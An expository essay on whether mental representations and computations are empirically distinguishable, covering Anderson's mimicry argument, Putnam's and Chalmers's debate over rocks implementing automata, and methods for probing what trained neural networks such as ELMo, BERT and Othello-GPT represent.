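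Suppose that, in one theory, the mind encodes an input x as a state e(x), applies a process T, and then uses r to read off an answer. A rival theory has different states, and a one-to-one function f matches each original state with a rival state. The function f⁻¹ translates back. The rival then needs these processes:

e\*(x) = f(e(x))

T\*(s) = f(T(f⁻¹(s)))

r\*(s) = r(f⁻¹(s))

The rival's answer is r\*(T\*(e\*(x))). Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, which leaves r(T(e(x))), the original answer.

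For example, take a 3-by-3 array, with rows and columns numbered from zero and marks at (0,0) and (0,1). A quarter turn clockwise moves the marks to (0,2) and (1,2). A rival theory represents the original marks as two sentences, "there is a mark in row 0, column 0" and "there is a mark in row 0, column 1". Its rotation process changes the numbers in each sentence so that the new row is the old column and the new column is 2 minus the old row. The sentences now give (0,2) and (1,2). Both theories predict that a person asked whether there is a mark in the top right corner will answer "yes".

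The equations give f(T(s)) = T\*(f(s)), which is Hoare's condition for a correct representation. Hoare's programmer has to prove that the two sides match, but here the match is guaranteed because the theorist constructs the rival's operation from the original one.

Because f is one-to-one, the construction works only if both representations preserve the same distinctions. A list that records only that one mark is to the left of the other can't mimic the array, since it doesn't record whether the marks are one column apart or two. The theorist must also be free to assume any process that the translation requires. To match response times as well as answers, the rival must not take extra time over complicated images. The evidence must also be behavioural. Anderson allowed that decisive physiological data could settle the matter. Parsimony and efficiency might also show whether people have separate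 codes for pictures and words or a single abstract code.

Where these conditions hold, the two theories predict the same behaviour, so relative to that evidence they differ only in notation. The claim that images are pictorial is then empty relative to the same evidence if it sets no limits on the processes that operate on them.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support this conclusion, and listed five fallacies:

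- behavioural data can't distinguish rival models;
- an invertible function connects the states of rival theories;
- a propositional model (one that uses statements) deserves as much credibility as an image model if it can account for the same data;
- propositional descriptions make parsimonious models;
- image models can't support research until someone makes them fully explicit.

The criticism about the invertible function seems the most serious because the proof depends on that function. Theories that psychologists actually propose may preserve different information, in which case they can predict different behaviour.

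Kosslyn and colleagues add that a model that mimics another may have to copy predictions that its own structure gives no reason to expect. An array stores shape and orientation together, so a tilted letter must be rotated before it can be compared with an upright one. A list of statements can record orientation separately, so the shapes can be compared without rotation. The array model also predicts that larger images take longer to rotate, because each small turn involves more cells, and early data seemed to agree. A list can reproduce both effects only with added rules, which is the same complaint Pylyshyn made about the array.

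Hayes-Roth, however, criticized Kosslyn's model in a 1979 commentary, objecting that it predicted large images would be quicker to inspect but slower to rotate, with no common principle behind the two predictions.

Anderson's 1978 paper already answers some of these charges. It allows parsimony and efficiency to count in favour of one mimic over another. It also defends image theories against the charge that they are incoherent. Anderson described a deliberately crude one, in which arrays of coloured dots are linked to strings of words, and argued that the usual objections to pictures in the head fail against it. Anderson can also accept Hayes-Roth's claim that representations affect performance, provided that something limits the processes. The disagreement is about whether psychologists have independent grounds for such limits.

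### Hinton's imagery without arrays

Anderson designed his rival to make the same predictions as the array theory, but *Imagery without arrays* (1979), a commentary by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a rival that makes different predictions. Hinton suggested that an image is a structural description, a network whose nodes stand for objects and their parts and whose links specify spatial relations in three dimensions. Each node also records how its object is placed relative to the viewer. In this account, the mind imagines an object turning by gradually changing the numbers for its orientation and leaving the rest of the description unchanged.

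Limited precision in stored positions can explain why people seem to zoom in on an imagined object to see its details. Suppose that each stored position could be wrong by up to 0.1 units. The distance between two points 10 units apart is then wrong by at most 2%. If someone imagines the object so small that the points are only 0.4 units apart, the error can reach 50%. Enlarging the image makes the relations between points easier to compute, and this explanation doesn't require an array.

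Hinton's evidence against arrays uses two equilateral triangles of the same size. One points up, and the other points down with its tip on the middle of the first triangle's base. The same lines also form two overlapping parallelograms that slant in opposite directions. People who imagine the triangles often find the small diamond where the triangles overlap, but have much more trouble finding the parallelograms, which are easier to see in a drawing. If the image were an array of unlabelled points, people should be able to divide it up in new ways, as they can a drawing. A structural description explains the difficulty, because it already divides the figure into triangles.

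Pylyshyn cites a similar result from Peter Slezak. People memorised shapes that look like something else after a quarter turn. When they rotated the shapes in their minds, nobody could say what the shapes now looked like. But they could draw the shapes from memory, turn the paper and immediately see the new likeness. Other experiments did find that people could reinterpret some mental images, though usually in a different way from how they reinterpret pictures.

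Hinton admits that his theory doesn't explain why people find gradual changes to an image easier than sudden ones, which is one of the main facts the array model was meant to explain. A defender of arrays could also add labels that group the points into triangles, but then the labels would explain the difficulty and the array would add nothing to the explanation.

### Fixed limits and the visual cortex

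Kosslyn and colleagues thought that instructions could not change some properties of the visual buffer. They predicted that nobody could make it four-dimensional at will or give it an arbitrary pattern of sharpness. They also had evidence that its size is limited. People imagined walking towards an object until it seemed too large to fit in the image, and then estimated how far away it was. For pictures they had just seen, the visual angle at this point stayed roughly constant, so an object twice as long became too large at about twice the distance.

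Pylyshyn replies that people may be unable to imagine a four-dimensional block because they don't know how one would look. But they know roughly how much they can see at once, so they could reproduce that limit without an inner screen. Farah and colleagues had studied a patient who developed tunnel vision after surgery on the visual cortex, and whose mental images had narrowed too. This looks like damage to a shared mechanism, but the patient had nearly a year before testing to learn how the world now looked. Testing soon after the operation would have separated the two explanations better.

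Researchers could test the literal version of the claim in early visual cortex, which contains a map of the retina: neighbouring points in the eye generally correspond to neighbouring points in the brain. In 1982, Tootell and colleagues trained monkeys to stare at a pattern of flashing lights and afterwards found a matching pattern of metabolic activity in their cortex. In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people's brains as they formed mental images. Small mental images produced more activity towards the back of the visual region and large ones more towards the front, as small and large visible objects do. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence that mental images are depictive.

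In 2002, Pylyshyn answered that the brain scans showed activity in a different place, but not over a larger area. The activity could explain how long people took to scan their mental images only if longer imagined distances covered longer stretches of cortex. Most other brain-scanning studies had found activity only in later visual areas, and some people with cortical blindness could still form images. People also scan imagined scenes in depth, although the cortical map is flat. Even a perfect picture on the cortex might play no causal role, like the sum in the display-only adding machine.

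The brain scans are still some evidence, because a theory that said only that images consist of statements gave no reason to expect small and large images to follow the order of the retinal map. But they didn't test whether people use distances on that map when they scan a mental image.

### What would have given the claim content

To make the functional-space claim testable, its defenders could have fixed the rules of movement before running the experiments. Their own model suggests how. Early results indicated that shifting an image was quicker for short distances and redrawing it was quicker for long ones. Suppose that people always use the quicker method unless told otherwise. Response times should then rise with distance until shifting takes as long as redrawing, and stay flat after that. If b is the total time when people redraw, the change comes at

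d = v(b − a)

Suppose people scan an image at 10 centimetres per second, take half a second to hear the word and press the button, and take 1.5 seconds in total when they redraw the image instead. Response times should then level off at 10 centimetres. If experimenters measured these values in one task and used them to predict another, times that kept rising up to 20 centimetres, or that were flat from the start, would count against the theory.

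Timing alone would not rule out a list with suitable waiting rules. An intervention could help to do so, as it helped to identify the 4-by-5 grid. Researchers would first have to identify which brain states stand for which places on the imagined map. They could then disturb the state for a spot halfway between the church and the beach while someone scans from one to the other. If scanning passes through that spot, the disturbance should delay or disrupt the scan, but it should have no effect when the person jumps straight to the beach. A list of distances with a waiting rule has no state for the halfway point, so it gives no reason to expect this difference.

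## Can any physical system be described as running any program?

Anderson's construction produces a rival theory of the human mind alone. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that anyone who can freely choose how to map physical states to program states can describe an ordinary rock as running any program of a simple kind. If he is right, the claim that a system runs a particular program is true of almost everything, and no observation could count against it.

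Putnam was attacking a view he had proposed in the 1960s, that to have a mind is to run the right program. If a brain has a mind because of the program it runs, and a rock runs the same program, then the rock has a mind too. Putnam concluded that the view was wrong.

### A rock that runs ABABABA

Putnam's example of a program is a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a limited number of states and has a rule for which state follows each. His automaton takes no input and has two states, A and B, with the rules A → B and B → A. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA.

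Putnam makes the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes its central steps. Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that its total state, which includes every physical detail, never repeats, because the rock is constantly affected by outside radiation and gravity, which change as a clock does.

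Let s₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no total state recurs, these sets do not overlap. Putnam then sorts them into two groups:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The mapping says that a counts as A and b counts as B.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
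|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's total state is in | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The definitions of a and b do not refer to time. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out which physical states belong to which group. If the rock returned to a total state from s₃ next week, it would be in a again.

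The same seven minutes can also be described as a run of other automata, such as one with the rules P → Q, Q → R and R → R. If s₁ counts as P, s₂ as Q and s₃ to s₇ as R, the rock runs PQRRRRR while it runs ABABABA. Hoare's equation holds at every step of both runs because Putnam's method groups the states so that it does.

Curtis-Trudel (2024) points out in *Computation in Context* that the argument about rocks depends only on how many states a system has, not on what those states are like or how they affect one another. He describes a robot that has just crossed an obstacle course. Some route-finding program fits whichever path it took, so we can always explain its path afterward. But the robot also runs programs that would take it elsewhere, so we can't use this kind of description to predict its next turn.

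The philosopher John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all of them moving, but says a sceptic could fairly ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Jack Copeland proved a version of the claim in 1996. In his proof, the parts of the wall that count as the computer's registers can change from one moment to the next.

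### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock to one run of the automaton rather than to the automaton itself. Under a rule such as A → B, the system would enter B whenever it was in A, so the matching physical transition has to be reliable. If a little more sunlight had reached the rock at 12:01, it might have entered a total state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he assumes that we also know every outside influence during that next minute. Chalmers replies that this is hardly more interesting than saying that the next state is fixed once we fix it.

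An automaton also has rules for states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose Putnam's machine has three more states, with the rules C → D, D → E and E → C. The run ABABABA visits none of them, so the mapping gives them no physical counterparts. One could pick an unused state of the rock and call it C, and pick another and call it D, but there is no reason to expect the rock to go from the first to the second.

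Putnam objected that claims about what would have happened are vague because they depend on which imaginary situations count as similar to the real one. Chalmers's condition avoids such comparisons by requiring only that, as a matter of natural law, the system goes from state a to state b however it came to be in a. In practice, the mapping has to hold when someone intervenes on the system, as well as fit a recording of its behavior.

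The condition is surprisingly easy to meet. Chalmers imagines a system that contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. The five-state automaton then has this mapping:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
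| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | C |

Each tick moves the system one cell to the right, and each move follows the automaton's rules. Someone who turns the dial to 2 at the start will get the sequence C, D, E, C. The states that Putnam's run never visited now have counterparts that behave correctly, and because the clock is reliable, extra sunlight doesn't disrupt the sequence. Chalmers assumes that the clock never runs out of states, so there is always a next cell to move to. Every system with such a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

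Chalmers argues that the problem comes from using automata without input. Each state of such an automaton can lead to only one next state, so the whole machine consists of one or more chains of states that end in loops. A clock already has that structure. A theory of the mind needs machines that could have gone through different states if they had received different input.

### Two machines that always print zero

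Putnam accepted that a rock can't run a program that takes real inputs and gives real outputs, because it lacks the right ones. But he claimed that any system with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates the claim with two machines. One prints zero whatever number it receives. The other calculates exhaustively whether the number is prime, but prints zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. Both give the same outputs for all inputs, but most people would say that only the second tests for primes.

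A clock and a dial can't turn the simple machine into the prime-tester, because a clock goes through the same states whatever the input. Chalmers therefore replaces the clock with an input memory, such as a tape recorder, which enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

Suppose the prime-tester tries one divisor per step, starting with 2, and the recorder also logs a blank for each step at which no number arrives. After the input 7, the recorder holds "7", then "7, blank", then "7, blank, blank". Under the mapping, "7, blank" counts as dividing 7 by 2, and "7, blank, blank" counts as dividing 7 by 3. If the input had been 9, the recorder would have held "9, blank, blank", which counts as dividing 9 by 3 and finding that it is not prime. If an experimenter wipes the tape and writes "9, blank", the next state will also be correct. The dial covers any states that the prime-tester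 can't reach from its usual starting point. So the machine that prints zero, with a recorder and a dial attached, implements the prime-tester. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

The log of queue requests was also an input memory, but there we could detect the trick using the requirement about outputs. Here every correct output is zero, so a system can meet that requirement by always outputting zero. For a machine with more varied outputs, meeting it would show that the system gets the right answers, but not that it follows the steps the automaton describes.

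The result means that two people who would behave alike in all circumstances run the same automata, provided that each carries a video camera and a dial. Saying that minds depend on internal organisation then adds almost nothing to saying that they depend on behaviour.

In 1996 Chalmers considered requiring a machine's parts to influence what it prints, which would exclude the recorder, but he saw a difficulty. In a genuine prime-tester that always prints zero, the calculation does not influence the output either, just as the sum did not in the display-only adding machine. Shagrir reports that Chalmers nevertheless added a requirement of this kind in 2012, so that the memory and the dial must be causally connected to the outputs.

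### Machines with separate parts

Chalmers's main solution is to describe programs by a different kind of machine, the combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a list of values, one for each part:

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

The rules determine each part's new value from the old values of all the parts and the input. In a physical system that implements the machine, each part must correspond to a separate region. A prime-tester might hold the number in one region and the current divisor in another. An experimenter could then change the divisor from 3 to 5 and leave the number at 7. The tape recorder doesn't allow this, because "7, blank, blank" stands for the number and the divisor together.

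An example shows why separate parts restrict the mapping. Two memory cells, X and Y, each hold 0 or 1 and swap values at every tick. Someone tries to interpret two clocks that don't influence each other as this machine. The first clock goes through states p₁, p₂, p₃, which are mapped to X being 0, 1, 0. The second goes through q₁, q₂, q₃, which are mapped to Y being 1, 0, 1.

| | First clock | Second clock | X and Y under the mapping | X and Y under the rule |
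|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | p₁ | q₁ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| One tick later | p₂ | q₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Start with the second clock moved ahead | p₁ | q₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One tick later | p₂ | q₃ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The mapping fits the ordinary run but fails when the experimenter changes only one clock. Relabeling the states won't help, because the first clock always goes from p₁ to p₂, so p₂ would have to count as 1 when Y had been 1 and as 0 when Y had been 0.

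A false implementation can avoid this problem only if every part records the earlier states of all the parts. Chalmers describes a three-part system in which each part stores a copy of everything all three contained a moment before. The system triples in size at every step and would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so it could not exist for long. Chalmers admits that it would still satisfy his definition, though he thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to state this exactly.

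### Does the requirement of separate parts work?

Sprevak argues that combinatorial automata do not block Putnam's argument, because they are easy to rewrite as ordinary automata. A list of values can become one number if each value is the exponent of a different prime, so [1, 2, 1] becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. The rules for lists then become rules for single numbers, and the result is an ordinary automaton with the same states and transitions. Formally, the two machines look like notational variants, so any real difference has to come from requiring separate parts of the machine to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Chalmers agrees that without some such requirement the two kinds of machine would have the same implementations.

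A genuine computation does not need a separate physical region for each value. Signals at different radio frequencies can carry different values through the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled along the same column of mercury, and told them apart by their timing. An ordinary PC moves data around its memory as it runs. Chalmers had mentioned this last case and thought a looser condition might cover it.

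Sprevak also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. One can divide a rock into neighbouring regions, one for each part of the automaton. Each region is a physical system that constantly changes, so by Putnam's method it implements any automaton. What happens at the border between two regions can count as the input that one part receives from another. With suitable mappings, the whole rock then goes through the right series of lists.

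For a single run, this seems correct. But the two clocks also passed for a single run and failed when only one of them changed. Sprevak says the argument isn't hard to extend to transitions that would have happened under other conditions, but he doesn't work out the extension. According to Chalmers, a false implementation has to grow without limit at that step. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, also suggests that finite combinatorial automata without input have trivial implementations very similar to those they were supposed to exclude. Shagrir, by contrast, thinks that Chalmers largely succeeds. A rock may still implement an automaton with a single state, but that isn't a problem as long as it doesn't implement everything a laptop does.

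Sprevak also objects that rewriting a Turing machine as a combinatorial automaton loses some of its structure, a problem that matters for functional descriptions in general. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head with its own internal states moves along a tape and reads or writes symbols. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass every square in between, whereas a combinatorial automaton can use the value of any part immediately. Added rules could make the automaton step through the intervening squares, but the restriction would then come from those rules and not from the design of the machine. Pylyshyn made the same complaint about arrays that represent mental images. The rewritten machine also has no distinction between the head, which controls the computation, and the tape, which holds the data. So two descriptions can agree on every state and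 transition while one omits something that a programmer would consider part of how the machine works.

### Restricting the mapping in other ways

Many people first object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real physical state. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this objection. Sprevak points out that legitimate states also group together very different conditions. Many arrangements of particles have the same total charge, and a PC can store the same digit as different signals in different components. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* therefore proposes a condition on when two physical states can count as the same computational state. In an adding machine, slightly different voltages count as the same digit because the next circuit responds to them the same way. Putnam doesn't identify anything that responds the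 same way to s₁ and s₃.

Another approach requires the physical states to represent something. If nothing in the rock represents A or B, the rock doesn't run the automaton. Shagrir calls this an easy way to avoid triviality, as long as someone can explain what representation is, and Sprevak favours a version of it. But cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by the computations that brains perform, and that explanation is circular if a state represents something only because people interpret it that way. This approach also can't be used to find out whether a system represents anything, because that has to be known before the system can be said to run a program.

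Another objection is that whoever writes the mapping has done the computing. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) considers whether Searle's wall could hold a conversation. An observer could treat the wall's radiation as a code for suitable sentences, but then the observer would be doing the real cognitive work by interpreting it. Reading a running total into any stored list of prices has the same fault. So does the mapping for the tape recorder, since working out which state "7, blank, blank" stands for means running the prime-tester for two steps. A 2025 theorem extends the worry to neural networks if the mapping is unrestricted.

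Copeland's proposal, as Shagrir describes it, forbids mappings made up after the event. This excludes Putnam's mapping for the rock, because he needs to know which states the rock went through before he can group them, but it doesn't exclude the tape recorder's mapping, which anyone can write down in advance. We also can't simply ban mappings that take a lot of computation, because an encrypted file contains a definite text even though reading it without the key may take an enormous amount of work.

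### Accepting the result

Curtis-Trudel counts seven kinds of restriction that philosophers have proposed on which mappings count as running a program, and finds none clearly best. Schweizer thinks the search for a restriction is a mistake, and that we can accept that a rock runs every program. If cognitive scientists discovered which program the human brain runs, a bucket of water would run it too under some mapping. That would give the bucket a mind only if running the program were enough for having one, and Schweizer rejects that assumption. Geologists have no formula for exactly when a mass of particles is a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds.

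In this view, the behaviour that computational explanations have to explain keeps them from being trivial. A program for a Coke machine has to take real coins and deliver real cans, and its internal steps have to follow the chain of causes that leads from the coin to the can. Similarly, a program for the brain would have to predict what people say and which brain state comes next. If someone points out that a bucket of water runs the same program, Schweizer's answer is "Yes, and so what?", because the bucket does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation.

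By this standard, some accepted explanations are incomplete. Schweizer objects that the usual account of the brainstem cells that integrate eye velocity gives the input and the output but no steps in between, so it has nothing to map onto the cells' intermediate states.

Schweizer's requirements resemble the conditions that Chalmers and others place on implementation, but he treats them as standards for a good explanation of a particular subject. The disagreement matters a lot if running a program is supposed to be enough to have a mind, but less when testing whether a chip contains an adder. For that test, both philosophers would look for states that lie on the path from input to output and that would alter the output in the right way if they changed.

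Curtis-Trudel also does not dispute the triviality argument's first step, and compares it to a problem about counting. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that someone handed a pile of playing cards and asked for "the number" can't tell whether to count cards or packs. The same pile may be 52 cards and one pack. Counting is still not trivial, because "how many cards are there?" has a definite answer that one can get wrong. Similarly, once people have specified which physical states count as which computational ones, whether a system runs a given program is a substantial question. However, people who count cards already agree on what a card is, whereas researchers studying a brain or a trained neural network often have to identify its parts and test whether it runs the program at the same time.

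## Does finding information inside a network show that the network represents it?

Researchers often study a trained network with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. But the network may not use that information, and a powerful enough probe can succeed on almost any network.

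Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". The researchers take sentences in which people have labelled every word, run the model on them, and record the activation vector h for each word at one layer. They leave the model's weights alone and train only the probe. The simplest kind is linear:

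p = softmax(Wh)

W has a row of weights for each label. A label's score is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by that label's row, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W to give the correct labels high probabilities. The researchers then test the probe on sentences not used in training. A nonlinear probe has extra layers between h and the output.

### Why a strong probe can succeed on almost any network

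A probe with enough capacity can do the computation itself. For example, it could learn to add, and so output a running total from a layer that stores only a list of prices.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a general version. Let S be a sentence, R the model's activations on it, and T a property such as the part of speech of its third word. The mutual information I(T;S) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, so

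I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S)

If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function g turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying g is also processing, so

I(T;S) = I(T;g(R)) ≤ I(T;R)

The two quantities are therefore equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because exact matches between long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely. The assumption can hold just as well for a network with random weights.

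The claim "these activations contain information about parts of speech" is true of nearly every network that reads sentences, and we don't need an experiment to know that. If a probe fails to find the information, a defender of the claim can always say that the probe was too small or had too little training data. The claim is therefore empirically empty when tested only with unrestricted probes. It has more content when a layer might have discarded the information. For example, if a layer in a network that adds prices keeps only the total, no probe can recover the separate prices.

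### Control tasks and description length

The first widely used remedy was to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 as the real parts of speech. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so the only way to learn the tags was to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

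| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it is much better at memorising arbitrary ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

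Pimentel and colleagues objected that a probe learning a task is no different from a probe finding the information for it, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising words. They preferred to measure how much more a model's activations reveal than the word without its context. For parts of speech, they estimated that BERT, another language model from 2018, beat this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

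In some languages, the estimate of the information in BERT's activations was lower than the estimate for the baseline. The true amount can't be lower, because a perfect probe could work out the word from BERT's activations and then do whatever the baseline does. Real probes with limited data couldn't do this. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, but they did not attempt to provide one.

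Voita and Titov proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In a small example, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors for 1,000 words, but only Alice has the labels, which come in four kinds. She sends the first 100 labels at 2 bits each. Both then train the same probe on those 100, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the rest. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 1/2, each remaining label takes −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and the total is 200 + 900 = 1,100 bits. If the probe has learned nothing useful, each remaining label still takes 2 bits, for a total of 2,000. A short code means the probe found a strong pattern from few examples.

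Voita and Titov retrained the probe on larger and larger portions of the data. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags 515. A second method, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. Description length separates the two tasks much more clearly than accuracy does, and Voita and Titov found that it depends less on the choice of probe.

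These measures did not settle the dispute because they test different things. Selectivity reflects how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, while description length reflects how regular the relation between activations and labels is for a certain kind of learner. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, since either is easy to game alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, which made it look unselective even though other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. A random tag depends only on the word, and the network's activations usually identify the word.

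Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching test, where they are copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Such a control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test, and it doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

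### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

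A successful probe is enough for the first condition. To test the second, an experimenter reduces the information about the property without changing information about other properties, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

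The test for misrepresentation starts with an error made by the model. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits BERT's activations so that probes label the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now be more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

These tests depend on how the rest of the network extracts the property, which nobody knows in advance. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network and suggests limiting them, for example to linear probes or to the smallest ones that work. The edit should then succeed when measured with every plausible probe. Harding presents this as an ideal that real experiments can only approximate.

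*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar conditions for information and use but rejects the third, on misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The 2025 paper replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Under either definition, intervening on a network to correct a mistake is a good experiment, because random damage would rarely improve the network's answers.

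Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a case that meets the first condition but not the second. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks with new sentences in both tenses, where guessing the tense would be right 50% of the time. In one design, the probe identified the tense 82.2% of the time for the network trained only on past-tense main verbs, and 82.4% for a network trained on ordinary sentences.

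Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, the figures fell to 61.4% and 61.3%, still above chance. In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to tell whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Networks with fewer units retained less of this information.

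They inferred from the design of the task that the networks did not use tense, but did not test this by removing the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews an experiment that tested this kind of claim by deleting properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and measuring the effect on its predictions. The experimenters concluded that a model does not always use the features that probes find. An earlier experiment on subject-verb agreement had found a probed feature that the model did use, so each case needs its own test.

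### Information, usability and use

People who disagree about whether a network represents something may mean different things by "represent". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe three concepts of representation found in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

| A representation is a state that... | Typical evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
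| carries information | The state varies with the property | Whether anything could read it |
| is usable | A simple decoder extracts information relevant to a goal | Whether the system reads it |
| is used | Changing the state changes behaviour or later processing | What exactly the state is about |

To be usable, information has to be relevant and in a suitable format. The retina's signals carry relevant information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can't extract it. When a rat is looking for food in a maze, details of the wall's texture might be easy to decode from its brain but no help in finding the way.

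If representing something only means carrying information about it, as the broadest concept has it, then misrepresentation is impossible. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image from left to right will reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before. To call this a misrepresentation, we have to say what the information is for or how the person acts on it.

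Even evidence that a system uses information may not establish what the system represents. A region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's response to prey. Researchers have known this for decades and still debate whether the activity represents food or small moving objects. Requiring use can also exclude too many cases, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but may do nothing with until they learn the language.

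Baker and colleagues do not rank the three concepts, because each suits different research, but claims about some are easier to refute than claims about others. A claim about information is almost automatically true if any probe is allowed. Evidence can refute a claim about usability once researchers have chosen the decoder and the goal, and intervening on the network can refute a claim about use. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought of representations in a more demanding sense than they used in their publications, and none reported the reverse.

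### The board inside the Othello network

All three concepts apply to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the network only lists of the squares played, such as "F5, D6, C3", without the rules or any depiction of the board, and it learned to predict a legal next move.

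Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but never did better than 25.4% on the random network. A random network may carry the same information in principle, so the comparison shows that training had encoded the board in a format that a modest probe could read. They concluded that the format was nonlinear.

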